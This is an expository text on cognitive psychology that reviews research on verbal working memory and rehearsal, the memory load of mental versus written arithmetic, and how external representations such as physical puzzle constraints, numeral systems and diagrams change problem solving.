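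In three experiments, people remembered more letters this way than with ordinary instructions. They remembered nearly eight when they heard the letters they had to repeat and saw the rest.

Gorin, Camos and Barrouillet (2024), in *The maxispan procedure makes the phonological similarity effect disappear*, then used letters that sound alike. If people rehearse only a few letters, they should remember them perfectly even when the letters sound alike. They should not confuse the later letters either, because they don't store those by sound. The similarity effect did disappear from both parts of the list and, as Gorin and colleagues had predicted, came back when people had to rehearse too many letters.

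*On the interplay between maintenance systems in verbal working memory* (2026) extended this to words and made-up words of one or three syllables in five experiments. Maxispan instructions improved recall of both the repeated items and the later ones. But when people had to repeat more syllables, their recall of the later items fell nearly to the level seen with ordinary instructions. The researchers had expected this. They think that when the loop has too much to hold, people have to use attention as well to maintain the repeated items, which leaves less for the later ones.

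These results may explain why Souza and Oberauer's instructions failed. Their students had to add every new word to the sequence they were repeating. In maxispan, the sequence stops changing after the first few items, and people can repeat it with less and less attention.

### A speech plan in place of a store

Other psychologists doubt that there is a separate store for rehearsal to refresh. Hughes (2024), in *The phonological store of working memory*, argues that people remember a list by preparing to say it, using the same system that plans ordinary speech. When they hear the list, the way hearing organises sounds into sequences also helps. On this *perceptual-motor* account, someone repeating a telephone number is keeping a speech plan active, with no second copy of the digits elsewhere.

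Hughes gives a different reason why people confuse similar-sounding items. Speakers sometimes swap parts of words, saying "overinstated flate" instead of "overinflated state". Such swaps are more likely when the parts come before similar sounds. Similarly, a person planning to say "B, D, P" may say "D, B, P", because all three names end in the same vowel. Hughes reports that people make the same pattern of errors when they read lists aloud with almost nothing to remember.

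The main argument for a separate store was that the similarity effect survives suppression for heard items, which seemed to rule out speech planning as the cause. But Jones and colleagues found that in seven-letter lists, the effect survived mainly for the last few letters. People remember the end of a heard list especially well, and this advantage depends on how the items sound. When the researchers added an irrelevant spoken item at the end of the list, the remaining effect disappeared.

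Defenders of the store replied that people might have given up using it because seven letters plus suppression was too much. The effect did appear throughout shorter lists. Researchers then added an irrelevant spoken item at each end of a five-item list, and the effect disappeared again. It came back when a different voice said the extra items, even though the words were the same and people did about equally well overall. The change of voice shouldn't matter to a store that keeps only the speech sounds of a language. Hughes's explanation is that a different voice separates the extra items from the list, so people can again hear where the list begins and ends.

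The idea of a speech plan may also explain why people would rehearse even if it didn't help them remember. Souza and Oberauer suggest that a list of words in memory works like a plan for an action, and that such a plan tends to trigger the action. People might then repeat words because they remember them, much as someone with a tune in mind may start humming it.

### What each account can explain

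Sceptics who think rehearsal is useless can easily explain why people don't remember more when they rehearse more. It is harder for them to explain why people remember roughly four letters under suppression but six or seven otherwise. Barrouillet and colleagues argue that this difference should not exist if rehearsal did nothing. Sceptics can answer that suppression adds interference, so four is an underestimate. But in maxispan, people speak aloud while learning the later letters, which should also cause interference, and they remember those letters better than usual.

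The gain in maxispan could partly come from dividing the list into two groups, which often helps memory. People in the comparison condition had no particular instructions and may not have grouped the letters the same way. Grouping doesn't so easily explain why repeating longer words hurts memory for the rest of the list, since the division is the same for short and long words. An experiment in which people divide the list at the same point but don't keep repeating the first part would help separate the effect of grouping from the effect of repetition.

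People who believe in both rehearsal and refreshing can explain the maxispan results and the effect of repeated "ba", and can attribute the failure of cumulative rehearsal to overload. The comparison with "babibu" is harder for them to explain, because reading rehearsals from a screen should take little capacity, yet it didn't improve memory for order. Souza and Oberauer point out that most experiments in which suppression harms recall use letters, while theirs used words. People can remember a word partly by its meaning, but they have to rely mostly on sound to remember a letter. So repetition may matter more for letters, although Souza and Oberauer think the difference arises because irrelevant speech interferes more with letters.

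A result from Pougeon and colleagues counts against the idea that the loop can work without attention. They asked students to remember letters while judging as fast as they could whether digits were odd or even. When the students gave priority to the judgements, they remembered only 1.05 letters, even though they were free to rehearse. Another group, who had to keep saying "ba-bi-bou", remembered 0.95. If the loop could hold four letters without attention, the first group should have remembered several more. Perhaps they silently named the digits and so blocked their own rehearsal. Much of the little that remained was probably in long-term memory, because the second group still remembered 0.62 letters after counting backwards for another minute.

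In Hughes's account, the speech plan itself carries the order of the list. Hughes can therefore treat repetition as part of remembering, and can explain the mistakes people make with similar-sounding lists without assuming a special store. But a speech plan can't explain how people in maxispan remember the later letters while they are saying the earlier ones. They must hold the later letters in some other way, whether by refreshing them, picturing them or drawing on long-term memory.

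## Arithmetic in the head and on paper

Someone multiplying two numbers has to keep some figures available while working out others, and the figures that matter change with every step, whereas someone repeating a telephone number only has to reproduce the same digits.

The school method for 47 × 36 is to multiply 47 by 6, then by 30, and add the results. Someone doing this in the head first recalls that 6 × 7 is 42. The 2 is the last digit of the first product. The 4 belongs to the next column, so the person has to *carry* it, which means remembering it during the next multiplication and then adding it. At this point the person has to keep six digits in mind, which are the 2, the carried 4 and the four digits of the original problem.

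Next, 6 × 4 is 24, and adding the carried 4 gives 28, so the first product is 282. The person can now forget the 6 and the carry, but still needs 282, the 47 and the 3. Multiplying by 30 starts with a 0 in the units place. Then 3 × 7 is 21, which puts a 1 in the tens place and leaves a 2 to carry. The person now has to hold 282, the unfinished product ending in 10, the carried 2, and the 3 and the 4 for the next multiplication. That makes eight digits, slightly more than most adults can repeat back when they are doing nothing else. Finally, 3 × 4 is 12, and adding the carried 2 gives 14, so the second product is 1410. The person can now forget the original problem and add 282 and 1410 to get 1692.

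On paper the steps are the same, but the person has much less to remember:

| Step | Facts to recall | Figures that later steps need | On the paper | Still in the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply 7 by 6 | 6 × 7 = 42 | 47, 36, the 2, the carried 4 | 47, 36, the 2 | The carried 4 |
| Multiply 4 by 6 and add the carry | 6 × 4 = 24, 24 + 4 = 28 | 47, the 3, 282 | All of them | None |
| Write a 0, then multiply 7 by 3 | 3 × 7 = 21 | The 4, the 3, 282, the 10, the carried 2 | All except the carry | The carried 2 |
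| Multiply 4 by 3 and add the carry | 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 2 = 14 | 282, 1410 | Both | None |
| Add the two products | 2 + 0, 8 + 1, 2 + 4 | 1692 | 1692 | None |

With paper, the person never has to remember more than one digit between steps, and could write even that one as a small figure above the next column. The person has to recall the same facts with or without paper. The layout also helps the person keep their place, since an empty second row means the multiplication by 30 is still to come.

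Someone multiplying 47 by 36 in their head has to remember the carried digits and both products, 282 and 1410. Forgetting the carried 4 makes the first product 242 and the answer 1652, which is 40 too low. Forgetting the carried 2 makes the second product 1210 and the answer 1492. Someone who forgets the first product entirely will probably forget the second while recalculating the first.

People who are good at mental arithmetic might not use this method. They could work out 47 × 36 by subtracting 3 × 36 (108) from 50 × 36 (1800). This also gives 1692, but with fewer awkward figures to hold in mind. People may therefore change their method when they get a pencil, which makes mental and written arithmetic harder to compare.

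### Forgetting between steps

In 1978, Graham Hitch read out problems like 325 + 46 and asked people how they solved them. People worked in stages, such as adding the units, then the tens, then the hundreds. They forgot an interim result more often when there were more steps between calculating it and using it. They made fewer errors when they had a written record. In *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory*, Furst and Hitch (2000) attributed this to the smaller load on memory.

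When multiplying 47 × 36, people only have to remember the carried 4 through one multiplication. They have to remember 282, the product of 47 and 6, through two multiplications and an addition, all of which produce new digits, so Hitch's result suggests that they would forget it more often.

Hitch's result can't show whether people lose interim figures because the figures fade or because new ones interfere with them, since an extra step both takes time and adds new figures. The distinction doesn't matter to someone working on paper, because writing down an interim figure such as 282 prevents both kinds of loss.

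Hitch also found that people were slower and less accurate when a problem involved carrying. Imbo, De Rammelaere and Vandierendonck (2005), in *New insights in the role of working memory*, explain that Hitch thought a carry adds a step in which the person stores a figure in memory and then has to retrieve it in a later step. If the person has forgotten the figure by then, the answer will be wrong. Hitch and colleagues still give mental arithmetic as an example of how temporary storage supports thinking.

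Children might fail at large sums because they can't hold the numbers in mind or because they don't know how to add them. To find out which, Adams and Hitch (1997), in *Working memory and children's mental addition*, measured the largest numbers that English- and German-speaking children aged seven and a half to eleven and a half could add in their heads. The children could add larger numbers when the figures stayed visible during the calculation. A child who didn't know how to add such numbers would presumably have failed with visible figures too, so memory must have been part of the problem.

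Children who could add single numbers faster could also add larger ones, and the relationship was close to linear. This resembles the link between how fast people speak and how many words they remember. Slow adders may forget more of the numbers because they have to remember them for longer, or because adding takes more of their attention and leaves less for remembering. The same kind of linear relationship appears in counting span, a laboratory task in which people count several sets of things and remember the totals. Adams and Hitch therefore think that mental addition makes the same general demands on memory as tasks designed to test it. They found much the same pattern in both languages and at all ages they tested.

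Furst and Hitch describe an experiment by Logie, Gilhooly and Wynn, published in 1994, on how people hold numbers during mental arithmetic. People had to keep a running total of two-digit numbers. Given 23, 48 and 16, for example, they would go from 23 to 71 to 87. Some did this while repeating a word, which blocks silent speech. Others had to tap out a spatial pattern or produce random letters. Producing random letters takes a lot of attention because people tend to fall into familiar sequences.

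Generating random letters disrupted people's arithmetic the most, and repeating a word disrupted it less. Spatial tapping caused only a small problem, and only when people saw the numbers instead of hearing them. Overall, the disruption was much smaller when people saw the numbers. Most of the wrong answers were fairly close to the right ones. Logie and colleagues concluded that people need attention to carry out the calculation and use silent speech to keep it accurate.

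Logie and colleagues' experiment couldn't clearly separate holding the original numbers from holding the running total, or either of these from carrying. Problems with more carries were harder, but the additional tasks didn't make them harder still, so they suspected that keeping track of carries puts little load on working memory. Furst and Hitch doubted this, partly because every problem in the experiment had at least one carry.

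### Taking the numbers away

Furst and Hitch gave 30 students pairs of three-digit numbers to add. For 18 of the students, the numbers disappeared after four seconds, which is about how long it takes to read them aloud. The other 12 could see the numbers until they finished. All the students wrote their answers from right to left and were not allowed to make notes or use their fingers. They did some sums in silence, some while saying "the" once a second, and some while reciting the alphabet from a random letter.

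| Wrong answers | Silent | Saying "the" | Reciting the alphabet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Numbers disappeared after four seconds | 16.0% | 32.4% | 31.7% |
| Numbers stayed visible | 10.2% | 9.3% | 10.2% |

Saying "the" doubled the number of errors when students had to remember the problem but made no difference when they could see it, as you would expect if they used silent speech to hold the numbers. This also suggests that people don't need silent speech to recall a fact such as 5 + 6 = 11, since students had to recall the same facts in both cases.

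The statistics are less clear than the table. The most direct test is whether speaking did more harm to the students whose numbers disappeared than to the others, and this interaction fell short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* between 0.05 and 0.10). Furst and Hitch then combined the results for "the" and for the alphabet, which were almost identical, and compared them with silence. Speaking raised errors when the numbers disappeared (*p* < 0.001) but had no detectable effect when they stayed visible. So there is good evidence that speaking harms people who have to remember the numbers, but weaker evidence that it harms them more than people who don't.

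One limitation is that the group with visible numbers had only 12 students. Each did nine problems in each condition, for a total of 108 per condition, so the error rates of 10.2% and 9.3% represent 11 and 10 wrong answers. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect of speaking.

The four-second limit probably made the difference look smaller than it was. Most answers took five to seven seconds, so a fast student could do much of the work before the numbers disappeared.

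The comparison is unusually helpful for separating storage from the other ways marks can help. Both groups had the same numbers in the same columns and needed the same steps to add them, but only one group could look at the numbers again. Those students might also have used the visible problem to check their work, but that too depends on the numbers remaining available.

The experiment is better evidence about remembering the problem than about remembering intermediate results. The students wrote down each digit of the answer as they found it, so apart from the problem, they only had to remember the carry. Someone multiplying 47 by 36 without paper also has to remember one partial product while working out the other.

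Students rarely made mistakes on sums without carrying. When the numbers disappeared, students got about a quarter of the sums with two carries wrong if they were silent, and more than half if they were speaking. The most common identifiable mistake was forgetting a carry, as in 245 + 162 = 307. Occasionally a student carried when there was nothing to carry, or copied a digit of the problem into the answer.

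### Carrying takes attention

Furst and Hitch had expected the alphabet to interfere with carrying, but found that reciting it was too easy. In their next experiment, 24 students had to add two numbers while alternating between letters and days of the week. A student who heard "C, Thursday" had to continue with "D, Friday, E, Saturday". This alternation, called a *Trails task*, is hard because the person has to keep leaving one familiar sequence to continue the other.

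The numbers stayed visible this time, so students didn't have to remember the problem. In another condition they repeated "the" at the same pace, to separate the effect of alternating from the effect of speaking.

Participants got 4.6% of the sums wrong when they only had to add, 8.0% while saying "the", and 25.4% during the Trails task. The small effect of saying "the" was not quite significant. The Trails task also slowed them to about 15 seconds per correct answer, compared with just over six otherwise.

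Almost all the extra errors were in sums with carries. During the Trails task, students got about 1% of sums wrong when there was nothing to carry, 30% with one carry and 45% with two. When they only added, they got about 2% wrong with one carry and 12% with two. Their error rate on the Trails task itself also rose with the number of carries, from 10.5% with none to 24.7% with two.

Sums with carries take longer, but the extra time can't explain why students made so many more errors on the Trails task during them. To check this, Furst and Hitch had another 24 students do the Trails task by itself for between 15 seconds and a minute. Their error rate was between about 10% and 14%, with no steady rise. When the same students also had to add, they made errors on 15.6% of their Trails responses during sums with no carries and on 33.7% during sums with two.

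Carrying therefore seems to need attention even when people can see all the original numbers. Furst and Hitch think this is because it interrupts a routine. When adding 245 and 162, a person adds the units, then the tens, then the hundreds. The tens make 10, so in the hundreds the person has to resist simply adding 2 and 1, and include the carried 1 as well. Someone distracted by letters and weekdays may just add the hundreds as usual. This would explain why about half of the errors in this experiment were forgotten carries, while only 10% were unneeded carries.

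The students may instead have lost a mental marker that there was something to carry. The Trails task needs two such markers, one for the letter and one for the day, and people may be able to keep track of only a few at once. Furst and Hitch prefer the idea of an interrupted routine because it fits other research on control, but they say they can't rule out a lost marker.

How paper could help depends on which explanation is right. If people make carrying errors because they forget the 1, writing a small 1 above the next column would solve the problem. If they remember the 1 but fail to interrupt their routine to add it, the written 1 might still remind them. An experiment that allowed such marks would probably find fewer errors, but that alone wouldn't show which explanation was right.

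There is some evidence that silent speech helps store the carry. In the experiments of Furst and Hitch the carry was always 1, so students only had to remember whether there was one. Imbo and colleagues discuss newer experiments with sums such as 175 + 261 + 182, where the tens add up to 21 and people have to carry a 2. Blocking silent speech did more harm when people had to carry larger numbers. Larger carries also took more attention, perhaps because people are less used to them.

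When people multiplied a two- or three-digit number by a single digit, as in 27 × 6, blocking silent speech had no effect on how well they did. More carries made the problems harder, but didn't increase the harm from a distracting task. Yet someone working out 27 × 6 has to remember the 4 from 42 while multiplying 2 by 6, and Imbo and colleagues find it implausible that this takes no working memory. They suggest that the problems may have been too easy, or that Western Europeans have practised multiplication so much that they hardly have to think about it.

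They also doubt that people could solve something like 134 × 36 in their heads while doing another task. Experiments on shorter sums suggest that people would have great trouble holding the 282 in 47 × 36, but the experiments didn't test long multiplications like this, where a person has to remember the most.

Subtraction's version of carrying is *borrowing*. In 64 − 18, a person can't take 8 from 4, so they borrow one of the tens and take 8 from 14. Imbo, Vandierendonck and Vergauwe (2006), in *The role of working memory in carrying and borrowing*, had 20 students solve such problems while the numbers stayed visible on a screen. In one condition, the students repeated the Dutch word for "the". In another, they said whether each tone in a series was high or low.

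Judging tones slowed the students considerably, especially when they had to borrow. Repeating a word slowed them a little and made them slightly less accurate. So blocking silent speech can impair calculation somewhat even when the problem stays in view. One possible reason is that students had to remember a borrowed ten. Another is that speaking takes some attention. While calculating, they said "the" about 88 times a minute, compared with 94 when they had nothing else to do.

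*Dual-Task Studies of Working Memory and Arithmetic Performance* (Chen and Bailey, 2021) combined the results of 21 studies with 1,049 people. An added memory task made people between 7% and 19% slower at arithmetic. Tasks that mainly took attention slowed them more than tasks meant to fill a memory store for words or images.

Chen (2022), in *The role of dual-task experiments in working memory and arithmetic performance*, tried to repeat a well-known finding with 100 people. In the original experiment, people did arithmetic while remembering something verbal or spatial, and one kind of memory task harmed multiplication more while the other harmed subtraction more. Chen found no such pattern and concluded that general limits on attention explain most results better than separate verbal and spatial stores do.

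This makes it harder to conclude that any effect of repeating "the" must come from blocking a speech store. But general attention doesn't easily explain why saying "the" doubled errors when the numbers disappeared and had no effect when they stayed, since saying it is equally demanding in both cases. One could reply that remembering the numbers also takes attention, which left the students less for speaking. Either way, people have less to do in their heads when they can see the numbers.

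### A patient who could add with a very short memory

If people hold numbers by silent speech while they calculate, someone with a very poor memory for spoken numbers should be bad at mental arithmetic. Furst and Hitch cite an apparent counterexample, reported by Brian Butterworth, Lisa Cipolotti and Elizabeth Warrington in 1996. Their patient, MRF, could repeat back only three digits. When he had to do something else for a few seconds, he quickly forgot even single digits and letters, whether he had heard or seen them.

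Yet MRF could solve spoken problems such as 173 + 68 as well as other people. He could also do a test in which people hear a series of digits and add each one to the one before it. His arithmetic with fractions, decimals and percentages also appeared normal. Butterworth and colleagues argued that the usual account of what working memory does would have to change.

Adding 173 and 68 may not require much memory, even though the problem has five digits. A person could hold 173, add 60 as soon as it comes up to get 233, and then add 8 to get 241. They never have to hold more than one three-digit number and one small number still to be added. The test with a series of digits requires even less memory. Someone who hears 3, 5 and 2 has to say 8 and then 7, and only has to remember the latest digit each time.

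MRF may have been able to add despite forgetting so quickly because he was using the numbers. In the memory tests, he had to keep a digit while doing something unrelated to it. In 173 + 68, he could work on the numbers as soon as he heard them. If this explanation is right, he might have had more trouble with 47 × 36, where he would have had to hold 282 without using it while working out 1410. If he could do that as well as other people, his case would be much stronger evidence against a role for the speech store.

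Another reply is that MRF held the numbers in some other way, for example by picturing them. *Neural Correlates of Simple and Complex Mental Calculation*, a study of brain activity, found that difficult calculations involved areas the researchers associate with holding numbers visually. But it isn't clear how much most people rely on picturing numbers. Hubber, Gilmore and Cragg (2014), in *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, mention one experiment in which people had trouble adding numbers that sounded alike but not numbers that looked alike, and another in which numbers that looked alike did cause more errors. In their own experiments, remembering positions affected addition only slightly, while the demand for attention affected it much more.

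MRF could also have kept the numbers available by attending to them, or remembered 173 as a quantity instead of three separate digits. Repeating unrelated digits in order may be a poor measure of how well someone can remember a meaningful number. Patients with this kind of memory problem tend to do much better when they only have to recognise what they heard, so MRF may have remembered more than he could repeat.

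Having so many possible replies makes the theory difficult to test. If we assume that any patient who can add must be using some other store, no such patient could count against the idea that mental arithmetic needs storage. But the case does count against the stronger claim that people can only add numbers of this size by silently repeating them, because at least one person could do it without much silent repetition.

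It doesn't follow that other people do the same. The students whose numbers disappeared made twice as many errors when they had to speak, so they were probably relying on silent speech, even if they could have learned to manage without it. Someone who has had a poor verbal memory for years may well have found methods that a student wouldn't think of during an experiment.

### What remains to do with a pencil

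Someone with paper still has to recall arithmetic facts. For most adults, 6 × 7 = 42 comes to mind easily, and the students in the Trails task had almost no trouble with sums that only required adding single digits. But recalling facts may still take some attention. Hubber and colleagues had adults do additions such as 7 + 6 and 12 + 6, which stayed on the screen, while boxes around the problem turned red one at a time. In the hardest condition, people had to click whenever the red box was the same one as two steps earlier. This slowed their addition even when they had been told to give the answer directly from memory.

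It slowed them most when they had to count. Someone who works out 7 + 6 by counting from 7 has to keep track of both the current number and how many steps remain. These values change with each step and aren't on the screen, even though the 7 and the 6 are. So people still have to hold some information in memory when they can see the problem. To avoid this, they would have to write down the interim values too, and marking every step of a count would probably take more effort than it saved.

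Someone with paper also has to know which step comes next. Children sometimes use the wrong procedure, and their written work can then be neat and complete but incorrect. Imbo and colleagues give the example of children who answer 42 − 3 with 41. They take the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so they subtract 2 from 3 instead of borrowing. Other children write 801 − 158 = 553 instead of 643. They know that they have to borrow, but don't know how to borrow from a zero, so they take both borrowed amounts from the 8.

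These children haven't forgotten any of the digits, and they know their basic subtractions, so they would get the same wrong answers with a larger sheet of paper or a perfect memory.

Brain damage can cause an adult to make a subtraction mistake that some children make. Sandrini, Miozzo and colleagues (2003), in *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia*, studied a woman who understood numbers well and could still do much of her addition and subtraction, but had great difficulty with multiplication and division. When she had to borrow, she took the smaller digit from the larger one. In 132 − 18, for instance, she would subtract the 2 from the 8 and get 116 instead of 114. She seems to have kept her understanding of subtraction but lost the procedure for borrowing.

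Paper can support a procedure, for example by keeping the columns in line, but the person still has to do each step. If someone working out 47 × 36 forgets the carried 4 and writes 242 in the first row, the paper preserves the mistake as well as it would the correct 282. The person may then add the rows correctly and get 1652 instead of 1692. But the 242 is still on the page, so anyone who checks the work can find where it went wrong.

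## How external representations change the problem

People who multiply on paper don't have to remember interim results, because they have written them down. Other objects help in ways that have little to do with memory. A plug that fits its socket only one way can't go in wrongly, so nobody has to learn the right way. A map shows at a glance which of two towns is further north, whereas someone with a list of road directions would have to work it out.

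Zhang and Norman measured some of these effects with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of objects.

### Rules built into the objects

In the usual puzzle, three disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The player has to move them to another peg one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Zhang and Norman reversed the sizes, so that larger objects go on top of smaller ones, and told students a story. A waitress in an odd restaurant has put three oranges on the middle one of three plates. She has to get the large orange onto the left plate and the small one onto the right plate, with the medium one in the middle. There are three rules:

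1. She can move only one orange at a time.
2. She can move an orange only to a plate where it will be the largest.
3. She can move only the largest orange on a plate.

The shortest solution takes seven moves. The large orange goes to the right plate, the medium one to the left, and the large one on top of the medium one. That lets the small orange go to the right plate, where it belongs. The large orange then goes on top of the small one, the medium one returns to the middle, and the large one goes to the left.

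The state of this puzzle is which plate each orange is on, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. Students could see the current state on the plates, and a diagram showed them the goal. But they had to keep the rules and any plans in their heads.

In another version, students moved rings on poles. A ring can't come off a pole while another is on top of it, so nobody had to learn rule 3. In a third version, the objects were cups full of coffee. Again, students couldn't move a cup with another on top. They could also see that putting a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, so they had only rule 1 to memorise. The constraint against spilling relied on students knowing that a waitress shouldn't spill coffee, so it wasn't strictly physical.

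Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, gives the averages for 18 students who each solved all three versions:

| Objects | Rules to remember | Time | Moves | Mistakes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Oranges on plates | 1, 2 and 3 | 131.0 s | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings on poles | 1 and 2 | 83.0 s | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Cups of coffee | 1 | 53.9 s | 11.4 | 0.22 |

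Students did clearly better with the cups than with the oranges, but the difference between the cups and the rings was not statistically significant. Every mistake broke a rule that the student had to remember.

The students had learned the rules well enough, because each had to recite them twice without an error before starting. Zhang and Norman suggest that checking a move against a remembered rule uses working memory that people need for planning, whereas with cups they can see whether a move is allowed.

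The cups may also have given students a hint about where to begin. Since a small cup can't go on a larger one, it is fairly obvious that the smallest cup should reach its place first. Students did this in 16 of the 18 games with cups, compared with 11 with oranges and 10 with rings, though with so few games the difference could be chance. Such a hint would help because once the small or medium object is in place, the puzzle takes only three more moves.

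Some of the benefit could still come from storage. With the cups, students didn't have to remember two of the rules or check them mentally. A card listing all three rules would have saved them only the remembering. Zhang and Norman didn't test students with oranges and a card, but if those students had done as well as students with cups, storage would explain the whole improvement.

### More rules, or easier ones

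Zhang and Norman also varied the number of rules. They added a fourth, under which the large and small oranges can't share a plate unless the medium one is there too. One group of 24 students solved four versions of the puzzle with oranges and had to memorise every rule. Another 24 solved versions in which they had to memorise only rule 1, because the objects made it physically impossible to break the others. These objects included narrow straws that fitted inside each other, and tins of tea shaped so that the largest and smallest wouldn't stack.

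Puzzles with more rules need more moves, so the researchers divided each time by the smallest possible number of moves:

| Rules that applied | Fewest possible moves | Seconds per necessary move, rules memorised | Seconds per necessary move, rules built in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 7 | 21.5 | 9.0 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 8 | 18.5 | 12.5 |

The group with built-in rules made no mistakes, and the puzzle tended to get harder for them as rules were added. For the group who memorised the rules, the version with all four rules was no harder than the one with three. Students solved the four-rule version slightly faster, which could be chance, but they also made fewer unnecessary moves: 1.8 times as many moves as necessary with four rules, compared with 2.7 times as many with three.

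Zhang and Norman propose that students holding three or four rules in mind had little capacity left for planning, so they mostly went wherever the rules allowed. A fourth rule helped them by ruling out some wrong moves. Students with rules built into the objects could plan ahead, so for them the fourth rule was an added obstacle. If so, the objects changed how students approached the puzzle as well as how long they took. This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not measure planning directly.

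### The same ranking in another form

In the earlier experiments, the more helpful objects also left students with less to remember. Zhang and Norman's last experiment came closer to changing only the form of the information. It used nine versions of the puzzle, all with the same three rules, which students had to memorise. Each of the 36 students solved three versions.

In some versions, an object's size determined its rank, as with the oranges. In others, rank depended on vertical position, with the top object outranking those below, or on colour, with red outranking green and green outranking yellow. The equivalent of the plates also varied. Students either moved objects between three places or turned three-sided cylinders so that a different colour, or a circle of a different size, faced them.

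Students were faster and made fewer mistakes when height determined rank than when size did. Both rankings were visible, so students had no more to remember with one than with the other. This is good evidence that the form of an external representation affects how well people solve a problem.

They also did better when they moved objects between places than when they turned cylinders to show different colours or circles. That comparison is less well controlled, because turning a cylinder is a different action and its rules were more complicated to state.

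Students did not do reliably worse with colours than with sizes, even though colours have no natural order and students had to remember one. Remembering an order of three colours was probably too easy to affect their performance.

It is less certain why position works so well. Zhang and Norman borrow an idea from vision research, that people use an object's location to connect its colour with its size or shape. When location is already part of the puzzle, people can skip that step.

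### Multiplying with Roman numerals

Zhang and Norman compare 73 × 27 with LXXIII × XXVII, which also express the same information in two forms. Which form is easier depends on what one wants to do with the numbers.

Roman numerals work rather well for addition. To add LXXIII and XXVII, one can write all the symbols together, largest first, which gives LXXXXVIIIII. One then exchanges IIIII for V, VV for X, XXXXX for L and LL for C, which leaves C, or 100. One doesn't need to know sums such as 3 + 7 = 10. One also doesn't need to remember a carry, because the extra symbols stay on the page until exchanged.

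Arabic numerals have the advantage in multiplication. Multiplying 73 by 27 takes only four products: 3 × 7 = 21, 70 × 7 = 490, 3 × 20 = 60 and 70 × 20 = 1,400. They add up to 1,971.

Multiplying LXXIII by XXVII involves 30 products, because the first numeral has six symbols and the second has five. Most are easy. Multiplying by I changes nothing, and multiplying by X turns I into X, X into C and L into D, so LXXIII × X is DCCXXX. Multiplying by V is more awkward, since L × V is CCL, X × V is L and I × V is V. Adding DCCXXX twice, CCCLXV once and LXXIII twice gives MDCCCCLXXI.

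Someone multiplying with Roman numerals needs to know fewer multiplication facts than someone using Arabic numerals, but has to write and sort far more symbols. Arabic numerals require knowing the whole multiplication table and keeping the columns straight, because a digit in the wrong column has the wrong value.

It isn't clear how much worse Roman numerals are. Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, modelled written addition and multiplication step by step in Roman and Arabic numerals. They concluded that the two systems are computationally similar, though they acknowledge that many people dispute this. Zhang and Norman assume that Arabic numerals are better for multiplication. That is surely true for their readers, but those readers spent years at school learning the Arabic method. According to *Learning and understanding numeral systems*, it is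 still largely unknown why Europeans switched from Roman numerals between 1200 and 1500, despite much speculation about the older system's faults.

A fair experiment would need people who had practised both systems equally. It would also have to account for several differences between the systems, such as their symbols and their use of position. In *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, Zhang and Norman (1995) analyse number systems at four levels, including the base and the symbols.

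### Diagrams and sentences

Larkin and Simon (1987) provide useful terms for such comparisons in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. LXXIII and 73 are informationally equivalent, and the dispute is over how close they come to computational equivalence.

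One of Larkin and Simon's examples is a pulley problem. A weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C, and up to the ceiling. Pulley C also helps hold up the second weight. If everything is in balance, how much heavier is the second weight than the first?

Everyone Larkin and Simon saw attempt this problem used pencil and paper, though the physics is simple. If the first weight is 1, its rope pulls down with a force of 1 on each side of pulley A, so pulley A pulls on the next rope with a force of 2. That rope passes under pulley C and pulls up with 2 on each side, which supports 4. The first rope supports another 1, so the second weight is 5.

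Larkin and Simon turned the description into a list of short statements, such as that a certain weight hangs from a certain rope. By their count, a simple problem solver would have to look at 138 items in the list over the seven steps of the solution. With a diagram, the solver takes the same seven steps but hardly has to search, because the facts for each step are in the same place or right next to it.

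The exact number depends on how the solver searches. Larkin and Simon assumed that it goes through the list item by item. People with a better way of searching would need to look at fewer items. Larkin and Simon didn't time anyone solving the problem, so their result is an argument about how much work each form requires and doesn't measure how much either form slows people down.

A geometry problem shows a different advantage of diagrams. Two lines cross between two parallel lines, and one of the crossing lines cuts the other in half. The task is to prove that the resulting triangles are identical in shape and size. The proof depends on pairs of equal angles, but the problem doesn't mention angles. Larkin and Simon wrote a program that worked from the sentences. It first had to derive the points, line segments, angles and triangles, which took 41 steps and added 78 items to its list. The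 geometric reasoning then took only five more steps.

A person can produce all those angles and triangles by drawing four lines. Larkin and Simon assume that people then see them with almost no effort. This is plausible for such a simple figure, though a crowded one would presumably take longer to read.

Using a diagram also requires knowledge. A strong chess player may immediately notice an open file on a board, a column of empty squares leading towards the opponent, while a beginner sees only empty squares. Physics teachers often complain that students refuse to draw diagrams. Larkin and Simon reply that students who haven't learned to draw conclusions from a diagram will find it largely useless.

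### Drawing and rearranging things

Kirsh asks why people draw, point and move things around when they already have all the information they need and could, in principle, just sit and think.

Sometimes acting is quicker than imagining the result. In the video game Tetris, where players fit falling blocks together, turning a block on the screen is slightly faster than imagining it turned. People also rearrange things to make them easier to compare. Someone working on a long proof can copy a line from the first page next to a line on the third, and may then notice a connection between them.

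People also rewrite things to make them more explicit. The expressions √2209 and 47 stand for the same number, but 47 is much easier to add to 13. Someone with a perfect memory would still have to calculate the square root.

Kirsh's clearest example of a benefit of external representations other than memory uses two identical patterns of random dots, one of them rotated by four degrees. Nobody would notice the rotation by looking at the patterns side by side, but it becomes visible when one lies on top of the other. Both patterns are in view the whole time, so there is nothing to remember.

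Several of Kirsh's other examples do involve memory. A six-piece jigsaw is easier to solve by moving the pieces than in one's head, partly because the solver can see whether they fit. With twenty pieces, someone solving it mentally will also forget where the imagined pieces are. Kirsh also argues that some thinking is impossible without external things, but concedes that this is hard to prove, since some chess players do nearly as well blindfolded and a few people can multiply very large numbers in their heads.

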